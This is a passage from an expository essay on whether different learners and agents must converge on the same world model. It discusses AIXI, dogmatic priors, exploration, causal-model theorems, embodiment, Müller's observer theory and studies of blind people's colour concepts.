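The more policies and valuations an agent uses, the fewer models are adequate for it. In a world with 10 situations and 4 actions, a model of how actions lead from one situation to another has 360 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound which implies that 4 independent policies and 5 independent valuations leave at most 200 of these numbers undetermined. With the same 4 policies and 10 independent valuations, only the true model is left. So two agents that each have enough different purposes must end up with the same model of this small world, but agents with few purposes may end up with different models.

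Grimm and colleagues also show that an agent limited to simple models can do worse by trying to model everything. The model that best fits all its observations may be wrong for its purposes, even when another model of the same size would be exactly right.

### Minsky's case for agreement

In these examples, limited time and memory make learners diverge. Minsky argued in 1985 that such limits should make intelligent beings converge, because every mind has to use its resources efficiently and there are few simple ideas for doing so.

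Minsky's argument about economy starts from the number of things a mind could notice. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a creature that didn't group them would never see the same thing twice and could never learn from experience. He concluded that aliens would also divide the world into objects, look for causes and break hard problems into smaller goals. The argument is a good reason to think that every mind simplifies, but a weaker one to think that they all simplify in the same way, since the agents with one bit of memory each economised perfectly, yet they kept nothing in common.

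His other argument, which he called sparseness, deals with this objection for at least some ideas. With his student Daniel Bobrow, Minsky went through the simplest Turing machines to see what they did. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most of the others soon repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one. Minsky took this to be a seed of arithmetic. He expected that anything similar to counting but different from it would be far more complicated, so a growing mind would discover ordinary counting long before it found an alternative.

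Minsky supported this by trying to change arithmetic slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would have to be zero, and 4 plus 5 would be 3. Mathematicians use such systems, but a shepherd who counted that way would soon lose sheep. He argued that a small set of rules can have a vast number of consequences, and that there are too few small sets of rules to produce every slightly different version of those consequences.

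This seems right for counting, but the search gives little support for extending the argument beyond it. By one common count, there are 20,736 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and nearly 17 million with three states. The search covered a few thousand machines, so it sampled only the very simplest, and making a string longer is much simpler than multiplying or finding prime numbers. The search also used Turing's way of writing down machines. As with universal priors, a different set of basic parts would make different things simple, and we don't know what parts an alien brain would have.

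There are also far more long programs than short ones. About a thousand programs are exactly 10 bits long, but about 10^90 are 300 bits long, so there are many more chances for two different programs to do similar jobs. Minsky accepted this, writing that "at some point sparseness has to fail" because complicated things can have all kinds of variations.

Limits on time and memory therefore probably do lead different minds to the same ideas, when those ideas need little of either and are useful for almost any purpose. Counting needs so little memory that no creature has to give up much else for it. Learning the hidden string in Raz's problem takes far more memory, and the string is useful only to someone who expects more questions about it. Minsky hoped that the shared ideas would also include utility and linear approximation, which would help us arrange trade with aliens. He may be right,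 but neither appeared among his first few thousand machines.

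## Does high intelligence in an acting agent require a shared model of the world?

Solomonoff learners only watch, whereas people and animals also act, and their actions partly determine what they see next. Suppose Anna and Ben move to a town with two restaurants, one Thai and one Italian, and each tries both once. By bad luck, Anna gets a poor meal at the Thai place and Ben gets one at the Italian, and neither goes back to the restaurant that served it. After a hundred more dinners, each can predict very well how dinner will turn out but is still wrong about the restaurant they avoid. More dinners won't correct the mistake, because each keeps eating at the same place.

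### AIXI and a measure of intelligence

In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce observations and rewards as output. As before, shorter programs get more weight. AIXI finds the way of behaving with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and takes the first action in it. No program can do this calculation, so AIXI is a standard for judging real agents, as the Solomonoff learner is for predictors.

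Shane Legg and Hutter derived a measure of intelligence from AIXI in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally:

intelligence of an agent = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−description length of the environment) × the reward the agent expects there

The expected reward is a discounted total, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score, provided it and the measure use the same universal machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights.

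The weights strongly affect an agent's score. Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and rewards only pressing button A, while another takes 5 bits and rewards only pressing button B. Counting only these two environments, an agent that always presses A scores 1/8 and one that always presses B scores 1/32. On a machine that swaps the two description lengths, the scores also swap.

A high score doesn't require a model of the world either. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent can score almost as well as AIXI just by looking up AIXI's first moves in a long enough stored table, because later rewards count for less and less. Such a table exists, though nobody could write it out.

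### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter also proved that a badly chosen universal prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any fixed routine and never try anything else. The routine can be any that a program can follow, such as always pressing A on a device with buttons A and B.

1. Start with an ordinary universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable world.

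2. Add a "hell" world. While the agent presses A, this world produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that the ordinary prior gives them. If the agent ever presses B, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever.

3. Choose a small number ε, say 0.1. Give the hell world a weight of 1/2 and the whole ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, so that hell is ten times as probable. The mixture still gives every computable world some weight, so it is also a universal prior.

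4. Suppose that A has been paying 0.2 a press, and the agent expects this to continue. If it presses B instead, it expects nothing with probability 10/11, and at best the maximum reward of 1 with probability 1/11. So B is worth at most 0.09, and the agent presses A.

5. The agent updates on the result. The hell world and the ordinary prior gave that result the same probability, so the odds stay at ten to one.

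After a million presses of A, the odds are still ten to one, even if B would have given a reward of 1 every time. The agent reconsiders only if its expected reward from A falls to about 0.1, because it would then risk little by trying B. Observation settled the disagreement about the grue machine after a certain date, but here the agent gets the evidence only by pressing B, which its prior prevents it from doing.

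Such an agent may still predict very well. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own behaviour converges to the truth. So one AIXI with a dogma about A and another with a dogma about B could both forecast their own futures almost perfectly, yet disagree forever about what pressing either button instead of the other would do.

An agent may perform badly even if it knows the answer. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, with a dogma in favour of a routine that gets one bit in three right, so it does worse than random guessing. The agent may well have worked out which bit comes next, but it expects to lose all future reward if it departs from the routine.

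The machine behind this prior isn't very strange by the usual test, because for an ε of 0.1 it can imitate the ordinary machine with only about four extra bits. The invariance theorem then raises the limit on a Solomonoff learner's mistakes by only about four, but AIXI could lose most of its possible reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

A second bad prior applies to agents that care only about a fixed number of steps. Its machine reads one random bit for each step and uses it to decide whether to swap the agent's two possible actions before passing the chosen one on to the world. Every action then has the same expected result, and experience doesn't help because each step uses a fresh bit. All ways of behaving therefore look equally good.

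These priors also disrupt the Legg-Hutter ranking. AIXI with a suitable prior of this kind can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a given machine, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. We can also easily make ordinary AIXI score badly by working out its first action and putting nearly all the weight on a world that permanently punishes the agent for taking that action first and permanently rewards it for taking any other.

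Hutter had also shown that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But he and Leike later proved that the same is true of every agent, however foolish, because for any two agents that behave differently, some computable environment rewards the first forever and punishes the second.

This is a serious problem for premise 3, that there is an ideal way to learn which capable learners approximate. Solomonoff learners on different machines come to make the same predictions in a computable world, but ideal agents on different machines may never try the same things. The problem isn't confined to extreme cases such as dogmatic priors, which nobody would give an agent on purpose. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI fails to approach the best achievable reward in some computable environments. According to Leike and Hutter, this happens because an agent that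 discounts the future has to start collecting rewards before it has explored enough to correct its prior.

### Agents that explore

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), compares several agents that do better. One uses Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933. The agent picks a world at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior above, it picks an ordinary world about one time in eleven. B is the better button in some of those worlds, so the agent eventually presses it. If it then gets any reward, it has permanently ruled out the hell world.

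Another agent, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, explores for a while whenever it could still learn more than a threshold amount about its world. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. The threshold gradually falls to zero, so the agent keeps returning to exploration as long as there is something left to learn.

For Thompson sampling, the agent's expected future reward converges to the best that any agent could expect from the same position. For BayesExp, the gap between the two shrinks to zero on average over time. Both results hold on any universal machine. More recently, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of what can go wrong with AIXI, and suggests adding exploration such as Thompson sampling.

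Comparing an agent only with the best possible behaviour "from the same position" has a weakness, because an agent that walks into a pit with no way out still counts as doing well if no agent could do better from inside the pit. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that it already believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike proves that if every mistake is recoverable, Thompson sampling's average loss per step, compared with the best possible behaviour, shrinks to zero. But where some mistakes are fatal, as in a world with poisonous mushrooms, an agent that explores thoroughly might die before it benefits from exploring.

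Doing as well as possible also doesn't require knowing everything. If both restaurants are equally good, Anna can eat at one and Ben at the other, and neither loses anything by knowing only one menu. Agents that seek knowledge for its own sake are the most likely to share a full model. Leike reports that they learn even what would follow from actions they don't take, because they never have to weigh exploring against collecting rewards. But if they merely seek observations they can't predict, rather than information about which world they are in, they may spend their time watching random noise.

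### Snails and pondweed

Exploration can also settle questions that no amount of watching can. Suppose a survey of thousands of ponds, each visited once, finds that snails and a certain weed usually occur together.

| | Weed | No weed |
|---|---|---|
| Snails | 45% | 5% |
| No snails | 5% | 45% |

Snails may reach half the ponds by chance and carry the weed with them, so that it grows in 90% of ponds with snails and 10% of those without. Or the weed may reach half the ponds by chance and attract the snails, which settle in 90% of ponds with weed and 10% of those without. Either way, we get this table. Whatever we observe in a new pond is equally probable under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them.

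An experiment can change them. Suppose we put snails in 100 ponds picked at random. We should then find weed in about 90 of them if snails bring it, and in about 50 if they don't. Finding weed in 88 would favour the first hypothesis by more than 100 trillion to one.

Now suppose an ecologist can stock ponds, while two observers can only photograph them, and all three have unlimited computing power. The ecologist soon learns the truth, but each observer keeps whatever odds it started with. One might forever favour the snails nine to one while the other favours the weed by the same odds, although both predict every photograph equally well. The convergence theorem still holds, because it covers only predictions of what the learners will actually see. The observers disagree about what would happen if someone put snails in a pond, which nobody in their photographs ever does.

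The observers can sometimes find out which way the causation runs. If a disease wiped out the snails in one valley, they could see whether the weed disappeared too. They could also watch the ecologist, if they knew she picked her ponds at random. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that one can sometimes infer the direction from the table of probabilities alone by making further assumptions about how causes produce their effects. The observers' agreement would then depend on sharing those assumptions.

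### When competence requires a causal model

The observers don't need to know which hypothesis is right as long as they only predict photographs, but a landowner who wants to get rid of the weed does. Removing the snails would leave weed in 10% of her ponds if snails bring it, and in 50% if they don't. So perhaps agents that succeed at enough different tasks have to learn the same causes.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often take to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that it shows much less, because a "model" in the theorem can be a rule that gives the same response to every situation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and reacting without any internal model.

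Richens and Everitt prove that a certain kind of robustness requires a causal model. In their setting, an agent makes a decision whose payoff depends on the state of its environment, but the decision doesn't change that environment. Someone alters the environment, for example by fixing one of its variables, and tells the agent what changed. The agent must then choose well without further practice.

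Suppose an agent bets on whether a pond contains weed, and wins a point if it is right. It learns that, with probability q, someone has put snails in the pond, and that otherwise someone has removed all the weed. If p is the chance of weed after someone adds snails, the overall chance of weed is q × p, so the agent should switch its bet from "no weed" to "weed" when q passes 1/(2p). If snails bring the weed, p is 0.9 and the agent should switch at a q of about 0.56. If they don't, p is 0.5 and it never has a reason to switch. Anyone who sees only the agent's bets can therefore work out p. An agent with the wrong value of p will bet badly for some values of q. For example, at a q of 0.9 it might bet against weed when the chance of weed is 81%.

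The general theorem extends this to any finite number of variables. Suppose that no single choice is best in all circumstances, and that the agent chooses optimally after every such change to any variable, including random mixtures of changes. Then, for almost all decision problems, its choices determine the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that affect its payoff, directly or indirectly. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers, as when a cause changes how much a quantity varies but never its average. If the agent's choices fall slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most proportional to the shortfall, and some weak causal links may not show up.

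Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward where every patient has already received a certain drug. She can't experiment on the patients, so to treat them well she has to know how the drug affects their diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms she sees. She has to know about causes she never observes, but she can ignore anything that doesn't affect her patients.

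The assumptions are demanding. No doctor, for example, chooses well after every possible change to every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have to learn part of the causal model, but they haven't proved it.

### When competence requires predicting one's actions

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents whose actions do change the world. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent follows instructions of up to n successive steps, and its chance of success on each instruction is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

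We can again read the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose pulling a lever lights a lamp 30% of the time. We tell the agent it will pull the lever 100 times, and ask it to choose beforehand whether to aim for lighting the lamp at most k times or more than k times. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is below 30 and "at most k" when k is 30 or higher. We can therefore work out the 30% from the value of k at which its choice switches.

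For an action that leads to a given state with probability P, the error in the estimate we get this way is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is one half and the agent achieves at least half the best possible success rate on every instruction of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.10. For instructions of up to 10,001 steps, it is at most 0.01. So even an agent that often fails must have learned accurate probabilities if it can follow long enough instructions.

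The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire, the error bound for 101 steps is 0.006, six times the probability. Two agents could both be this capable while one expected such fires several times as often as the other. For agents that care only about the next state, Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance gives no information about the probabilities, so Brooks's view could still hold for them.

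Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some instructions, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities from their choices with a low average error.

These theorems are compatible with the results about dogmatic priors. An agent that never presses B fails at the instruction "press B", so it isn't competent in the sense that Richens and colleagues require. Richens and colleagues also exclude hell by assuming that every state is reachable from every other. This is a strong assumption for living creatures, because death is irreversible.

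### Uncertain agents with imperfect memories

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes some of these assumptions. His agents may choose at random, and they need to do well only on average over a set of tests. If they fall short by an average of 1% on tests with 10,000 attempts at an action, his bound on the average error in the recovered probabilities is about 0.03, plus a term inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

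He also covers agents that can't see the whole state of the world and have to rely on memory. Suppose the chance of rain is 75% after one series of observations and 25% after another. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way in both, so it wins half its bets on average, while an agent that remembered the difference could win three quarters. An agent that does almost as well as possible must therefore remember the difference. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the earlier theorem, but Nayebi notes that it still covers only goals whose outcome the agent can fully observe.

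How much an agent must know depends on how finely its tasks test its knowledge. Someone who only has to bet on rain or no rain will make the same bet whether the chance of rain is 60% or 90%, so two perfect bettors may disagree about the chance. An insurer who sells cover against rain at many different prices needs a more precise estimate. Nayebi proves that if an agent chooses perfectly between each bet and ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning, we can recover its probabilities to within about 0.05 on average.

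He can use the same tests to prove that some agents have something close to shared concepts. Suppose two agents both lose almost nothing on the same set of tests, and neither remembers any distinction that the tests don't require. Then we can translate each agent's memory states into the other's, at least for the situations that the tests cover. This is a special case, because real agents often remember more than they need and two agents rarely face the same tests.

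Nayebi shows that even perfect performance on all his tests doesn't settle what would have happened to the same individual under a different action. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure exactly those who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep the rest from recovering. A trial gives the same result in both cases, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Two agents could therefore agree about the effect of every action and still disagree about whether a particular patient recovered because of the drug.

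### What the agents have to share

Suppose a farmer and a fisheries officer work in the same valley, and both are as robust as Richens and Everitt's theorem requires. The farmer cares only about his wheat, and the officer only about trout. Rain and the level of the river affect both wheat and trout, so the two people must have nearly the same causal model of how rain fills the river. The farmer also has to understand wheat rust, which doesn't affect trout, and the officer has to understand mayflies, which don't affect wheat. Neither the theorem nor their own interests require the farmer to learn about mayflies or the officer to learn about wheat rust.

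The overlap grows as the agents' goals become more varied. Richens and colleagues' agents must be able to steer their world into any state, so two of them in the same world would have to agree on almost all of its transition probabilities, apart from those of rare events. But they wouldn't have to agree about causes that act within a single step. If snails and weed always appeared together between one observation and the next, and no action controlled one without the other, an agent could follow every instruction without knowing which brought the other. An agent therefore needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with changes to the world itself.

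An agent with as many goals as a person has would probably share much of our model of the world if it lived among the same things we do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) predicts less uniformity among artificial agents, whose models may cover different parts of the world at different levels of detail, depending on what each agent needs to predict and decide. The theorems can't be used to work out how much these models would differ, because they assume a fixed list of states, or of observations and actions, that is the same for every agent. In practice, agents in the same place can have different lists, as a trout and a fisheries officer do in the same river.

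## How much do body, senses and location change what can be known?

The proof that Solomonoff learners come to agree assumes that they receive the same stream of data. Embodied learners, which learn about the world through particular senses, actions and a location, never do. Even two people in the same room see it from different positions. The difference is larger between a trout, which feels changes in water pressure along its flanks, and a fisheries officer on the bank, who can't feel them but can read a map of the river. The proof wouldn't apply to this pair even if both had unlimited computing power.

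### What no calculation can supply

Suppose two species, A and B, live on the same planet. A senses the magnetic field and the tide, and B senses the tide and light. A star is either bright or dim each night, in a pattern that repeats every 20 nights. About a million patterns are possible, all equally probable at the start, and neither the field nor the tide depends on which one the star follows.

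After 20 nights, a member of B who knows that the pattern repeats can predict the star on every later night. A member of A with unlimited computing power could not do this after a thousand years. It lacks only the 20 bits that specify the pattern, but its data don't depend on those bits and so are equally probable under every pattern. Bayes' rule therefore never changes the odds between patterns, and A's guesses about the star are right half the time.

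A simple instrument would solve the problem. If someone connects a light sensor to an electromagnet that switches on when the star is bright, A can feel the pattern. After 20 nights, it predicts the star's brightness as well as B does, although it still doesn't know what light looks like.

A wouldn't need the instrument if the star affected something A already senses. Suppose the tide matched the star on three nights out of four, high when the star was bright and low when it was dim. If A knew this, it could count how often the tide was high on each night of the 20-night pattern. After 820 nights, it would have a more than 99% chance of having the whole pattern right. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 in a similar way, by calculating its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. A stays ignorant only if its data are completely independent of the star, and few things in nature are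 completely independent of everything around them.

Instruments can make up for a difference in senses only if a chain of cause and effect connects the thing to the learner. No instrument can detect what is happening now in galaxies so distant that the light they emit today will never reach us because space is expanding. The instrument also has to preserve the distinctions that matter. For example, a sensor that records only whether a star is "bright" or "dim" loses information about the star's colour.

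Someone also needs a reason to build a light detector. A has no concept of light and may never suspect there is anything to detect. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896 because uranium salts unexpectedly darkened a wrapped photographic plate. Since agents choose their own experiments, two species that could build the same instruments may build different ones.

Most of physics relies on indirect observation. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, notes that nobody directly observes an electron or a quasar. Physicists look at a dial or an image and interpret it. So a species with very different senses would start with different data, but it needn't be worse placed than we are to study electrons.

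### One world, many locations

Hutter's paper also suggests how learners with different data might still discover the same world. He divides the explanation of an observer's data into two programs. One generates a world, and the other extracts from that world what the observer perceives, so it has to specify the observer's location, orientation and senses. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observer's data so far, he prefers the one with the smallest total length.

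Counting only the length of the world program would give absurd results. A very short program can write out the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). Its output contains every finite string of bits, including a complete record of anyone's life. But the program predicts nothing until observers know where they are in that output, and specifying their position takes about as many bits as the record itself.

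Specifying a location in our own universe takes far fewer bits. Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits to pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 bits to pick out one person from 7 billion, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, though the shortest one might be a tenth of that. On these rough figures, moving to another planet changes very little of the total description. But the figures leave out the observer's senses and any random events, which could take far more bits.

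Hutter compares models of the solar system in the same way. An Earth-centred model describes fairly directly what an astronomer on Earth sees, but the planets' paths are complicated. A Sun-centred model has simpler paths, but the astronomer needs an extra program to convert them into the view from a moving Earth. The Sun-centred model is better if its simpler paths save more bits than the conversion program adds.

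Suppose the Earth-centred model takes 5,000 bits, the Sun-centred one 3,000, and the conversion 500. The astronomer should choose the Sun-centred model, because it takes only 3,500 bits even with the conversion. An astronomer on Mars would see the planets follow quite different paths, so a Mars-centred model would have little in common with the Earth-centred one. But if she also looked for the shortest total description, she would find the same Sun-centred model and add a different conversion.

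This is a good reason to expect some agreement between observers in different places, but Hutter doesn't prove that they will always find the same world. He assumes a single stream of observations and compares explanations of it. The shortest explanation of A's data about the field and the tide would leave out the star, because including it would make the explanation longer without improving its predictions. Two observers can therefore expect to recover the same world only to the extent that their data depend on the same things.

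### Starting without a world

Müller's *Law without law* starts with an observer and doesn't assume that there is a world. It describes the observer by a string of bits containing everything the observer currently perceives and remembers. It defines the chance of each possible next bit as the probability that a Solomonoff learner would give it. Müller means these as real chances, which apply even to an insect that has no beliefs.

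Müller is motivated partly by questions that physics doesn't seem to answer. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) describes a dying patient who has paid a company to scan him and simulate him on a computer. The patient wants to know whether he will really wake up in the simulation. Asking the simulated person afterwards wouldn't help, because he would say yes either way.

Müller proves that his observers may well find themselves in what seems to be a world with laws. For any computable world, there is a probability of at least 2^(−description length) that the observer's chances converge to those the world would give. This minimum is about one in a million for a world with a 20-bit description, and higher for simpler worlds. Müller doesn't know whether every observer is certain to end up with some computable world.

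Showing that two observers share a world requires another theorem. Suppose Alice seems to live in a computable world and meets Bob there. Her world determines the probability that she will see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow. But the probability that Bob will see the sunrise depends only on his own string of bits, so without that theorem the two probabilities could differ.

Müller proves that, with probability one according to Alice's world, the difference between Bob's own chances for his future bits and the probabilities that Alice's world gives them shrinks to zero as Bob's string grows. This follows from Solomonoff's theorem, because Bob's own chances are those of a Solomonoff learner and the probabilities from Alice's world are computable.

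We can use this result without accepting Müller's view of reality. Suppose Bob is an ordinary Solomonoff learner in an ordinary computable world, and Alice knows how that world works, where Bob is, what his senses detect and what he has observed so far. Then their predictions of what Bob will see next will converge, even if Alice never sees any of it herself. So learners who receive different data can still agree about the data that one of them receives. But Alice needs the right model of whatever affects Bob, which A couldn't get for the star.

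The agreement can fail if Bob's record is too short. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe Alice's world and Bob's place in it, but Bob has recorded only 50 bits. Many much shorter programs fit those 50 bits and predict something else, so Bob's chances will usually differ from those in Alice's world. Müller calls the Bob whom Alice sees in this case a "probabilistic zombie". He argues for this result but doesn't fully prove it. If Bob is an ordinary learner, he just doesn't have enough data yet to know what kind of world he is in.

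The proof also assumes that Bob's record grows forever and that he never forgets. Suppose a meteorite has a 99% chance of killing him in Alice's world. By Müller's postulates Bob must always receive another bit, so none of his own chances corresponds to her 99%. Müller thinks this apparent immortality is probably an artefact of leaving forgetting out of the model. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) concludes that shared reality is approximate in his theory and holds only in some domains, since nobody has fully extended the results to observers who can lose memories.

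Müller also considers observers who can't tell where they are. Some cosmological models predict that random fluctuations will occasionally assemble a Boltzmann brain, a brain with false memories of an ordinary life. Suppose there were 10^90 such copies of Bob's brain and only one Bob on a planet. Müller says that an ordinary next experience is still more probable for Bob than a chaotic one because, given what Bob remembers, it takes fewer bits to describe. Counting the copies would instead lead Bob to expect a chaotic experience, but Müller says their number is irrelevant.

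McQueen and Müller (2026) debate this answer in *Realism about the external world*. McQueen, a philosopher who believes in an external world, points out that Bob's state includes unconscious information. A Boltzmann brain's outer layers might already carry traces of the surrounding chaos, which would make further chaos predictable. Müller replies that random surroundings are almost entirely uncorrelated with the brain, so its state contains almost no information about them. This seems right for a brain that has just formed, but one that lasted a while would start to record the chaos.

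McQueen also asks what these are chances of, if there are no persisting selves and no world for them to live in. Müller answers that "What will happen to me next?" is a basic question, and he doesn't try to define "me". The theory also has little support as physics so far. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) notes that Müller's theory doesn't attempt to derive the known laws of motion, as he acknowledges.

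### Software and the body that runs it

Suppose a program steers a robot towards light. If someone swaps the wires to the left and right motors, the same program will steer it away from light. We can't say how good the program is at finding light until we know which robot it controls.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the performance of any intelligent software can only be judged together with the machine that interprets it and the body and surroundings in which it acts. As evidence, he cites Leike and Hutter's results on how much AIXI's performance depends on its universal machine. He compares the division between software and hardware to Descartes's division between mind and body.

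Bennett instead describes the mind as part of its environment. His earlier paper, *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022), gives the example of a person who solves a mathematical problem with pen and paper, so that part of the thinking takes place on the paper. In the later version of his theory, each body has an "abstraction layer", usually a finite set of facts about the world that its circuitry can express. The learner looks for rules that fit its examples and chooses the "weakest", the one compatible with the most possibilities. Bennett shows that this gives the best chance of success at new tasks, provided all the tasks that the layer can express are equally probable. Two creatures with different layers might not be able to represent the same tasks.

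This objection weakens the convergence theorem less than it might seem to. Bennett grants that the choice of universal machine matters little to a learner that only predicts. His argument applies to agents, and many agents can learn about their own bodies. A robot with its motors wired the wrong way round would soon discover the fault if it watched where it was going. The wiring would make a lasting difference only if the first wrong turn destroyed the robot or if the robot never tried turning the other way.

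Bennett's assumption that all tasks are equally probable is also doubtful. He defends it by saying that the environment would otherwise be making a value judgement about goals. But animals have to find food far more often than they have to do most other imaginable tasks, and this is a fact about how they live rather than a value judgement.

### A learner missing from its own world

Critics of AIXI raise the related objection that a Solomonoff learner can't represent itself as part of the world. Its hypotheses are all programs, and no program can do what the learner does, so none of them contains the learner. If AIXI controlled a robot, it might drill into its own processor to see what was inside, expecting to still be able to observe the result.

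Hutter's second program partly solves this problem because it places the observer's senses in the world. A learner could work out where its camera is and that a drill would break it. The problem is also smaller for bounded learners than for ideal ones, because bounded learners are themselves programs and their hypotheses can include descriptions of learners like them. However, a learner will rarely have enough memory to simulate itself in full.

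A Solomonoff learner would struggle to learn that it can die. Some of its programs stop producing output, and we could interpret their share of the weight as the probability that the learner's data will end. But in a computable world that share shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, so the learner becomes more confident that it will go on living. People learn that they are mortal by noticing that they resemble others who have died. To do the same, a learner has to treat itself as one more object in the world, and Solomonoff's theory includes no method for doing this. Two learners could therefore agree about everything they will ever observe without either of them realising that it can die.

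### Three tests

A person born blind is in much the same position as A, except that she can talk to B. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), many people since John Locke have had the intuition that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking blind and sighted adults about the colours of real and imaginary objects.

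The blind participants were less likely than the sighted ones to call a banana yellow or a stop sign red. But both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about objects they had never heard of. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, considers it almost certain that blind people get this knowledge from language. If so, other people's words give them the kind of information that A gets from its light sensor.

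Studies like this are usually small. For example, *Why blueberries are blue*, by Kim and Bedny, compared 20 people born blind with 15 sighted people. Blind people's knowledge also has gaps. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. Perhaps people rarely mention that bears are bigger than cows because anyone who can see a picture already knows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour to sort them into groups.

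Language models that learn only from text have even less to learn from than a blind person, who still has a body. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. Some scales measured non-sensorimotor features, such as how emotional a word is. Others measured how much people experience the thing through each sense, or how much they use different parts of the body to act on it. The models matched people best on the non-sensorimotor scales, less well on the sensory scales, and worst on the movement scales. Models that had also learned from images did better on the visual scales. The study used models such as GPT-4, so the gaps may be smaller now, but the order is what we would expect if text contains more information about feelings than about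 how to move the body.

*Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang et al., 2022) reports a much larger difference between two ways of observing the same thing. Suppose a source produces identical copies of a system of n quantum particles. One learner measures each copy separately and analyses the recorded results on an ordinary computer. The other has a quantum memory, so it can store a copy until the next one arrives and measure the two together.

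They proved that, for some properties of the system, the number of copies the first learner needs grows exponentially with n, while the number the second needs grows at most in proportion to n. If the first learner's number doubled with each extra particle, it would need about 10^30 copies for 100 particles. They also demonstrated an advantage for the second learner with up to 40 quantum bits on a real quantum processor. A faster computer wouldn't help the first learner, because measuring each copy separately destroys information that no later calculation can recover. It would have to change how it observes by building its own quantum memory.

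### One world, one science?

Rescher argued against "one world, one science" by pointing out that a science depends on the inquirers as well as on nature. He suggested that porpoises might have a sophisticated theory of how water flows but no study of crystals, and that mole-like creatures might never think to develop optics. A species whose surroundings had no magnetic rocks or thunderstorms might have no reason to study electromagnetism. He also imagined that jellyfish-like beings in a soupy sea, with few solid objects to measure, might develop a geometry of flexible shapes instead of fixed lengths.

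The best reply to Rescher's argument about senses and surroundings is that instruments can reveal what the senses can't. The porpoises wouldn't have to start with crystals to end up studying atoms, since they might want to know why water is thick or thin, why it freezes, and what it is made of. Human physicists began with falling stones and the movements of planets, and they now study particles that no human sense can detect. But this reply assumes that the porpoises stay curious and can build equipment under water. Rescher could fairly answer that we can't tell how often this happens from one species that has done something similar.

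Defenders of a shared science can also point out that we would never hear from most of the species in Rescher's examples. Any species that sent us a radio signal would probably share some knowledge of electromagnetism with us, even if most intelligent species had none. How much they would share is less clear, because people built compasses and steam engines long before they had a good theory of either. In *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), the physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner discuss whether aliens would ask the same questions about nature as we do, or be satisfied with the same kinds of answer.

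Neither reply deals with the difference in concepts that Rescher also expected. A porpoise physicist with the right instruments might predict the colours of light hydrogen emits as accurately as we do. Her theory might still describe everything in terms of flows and contain nothing we would recognise as an electron.

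## Do learners that predict alike use the same concepts?

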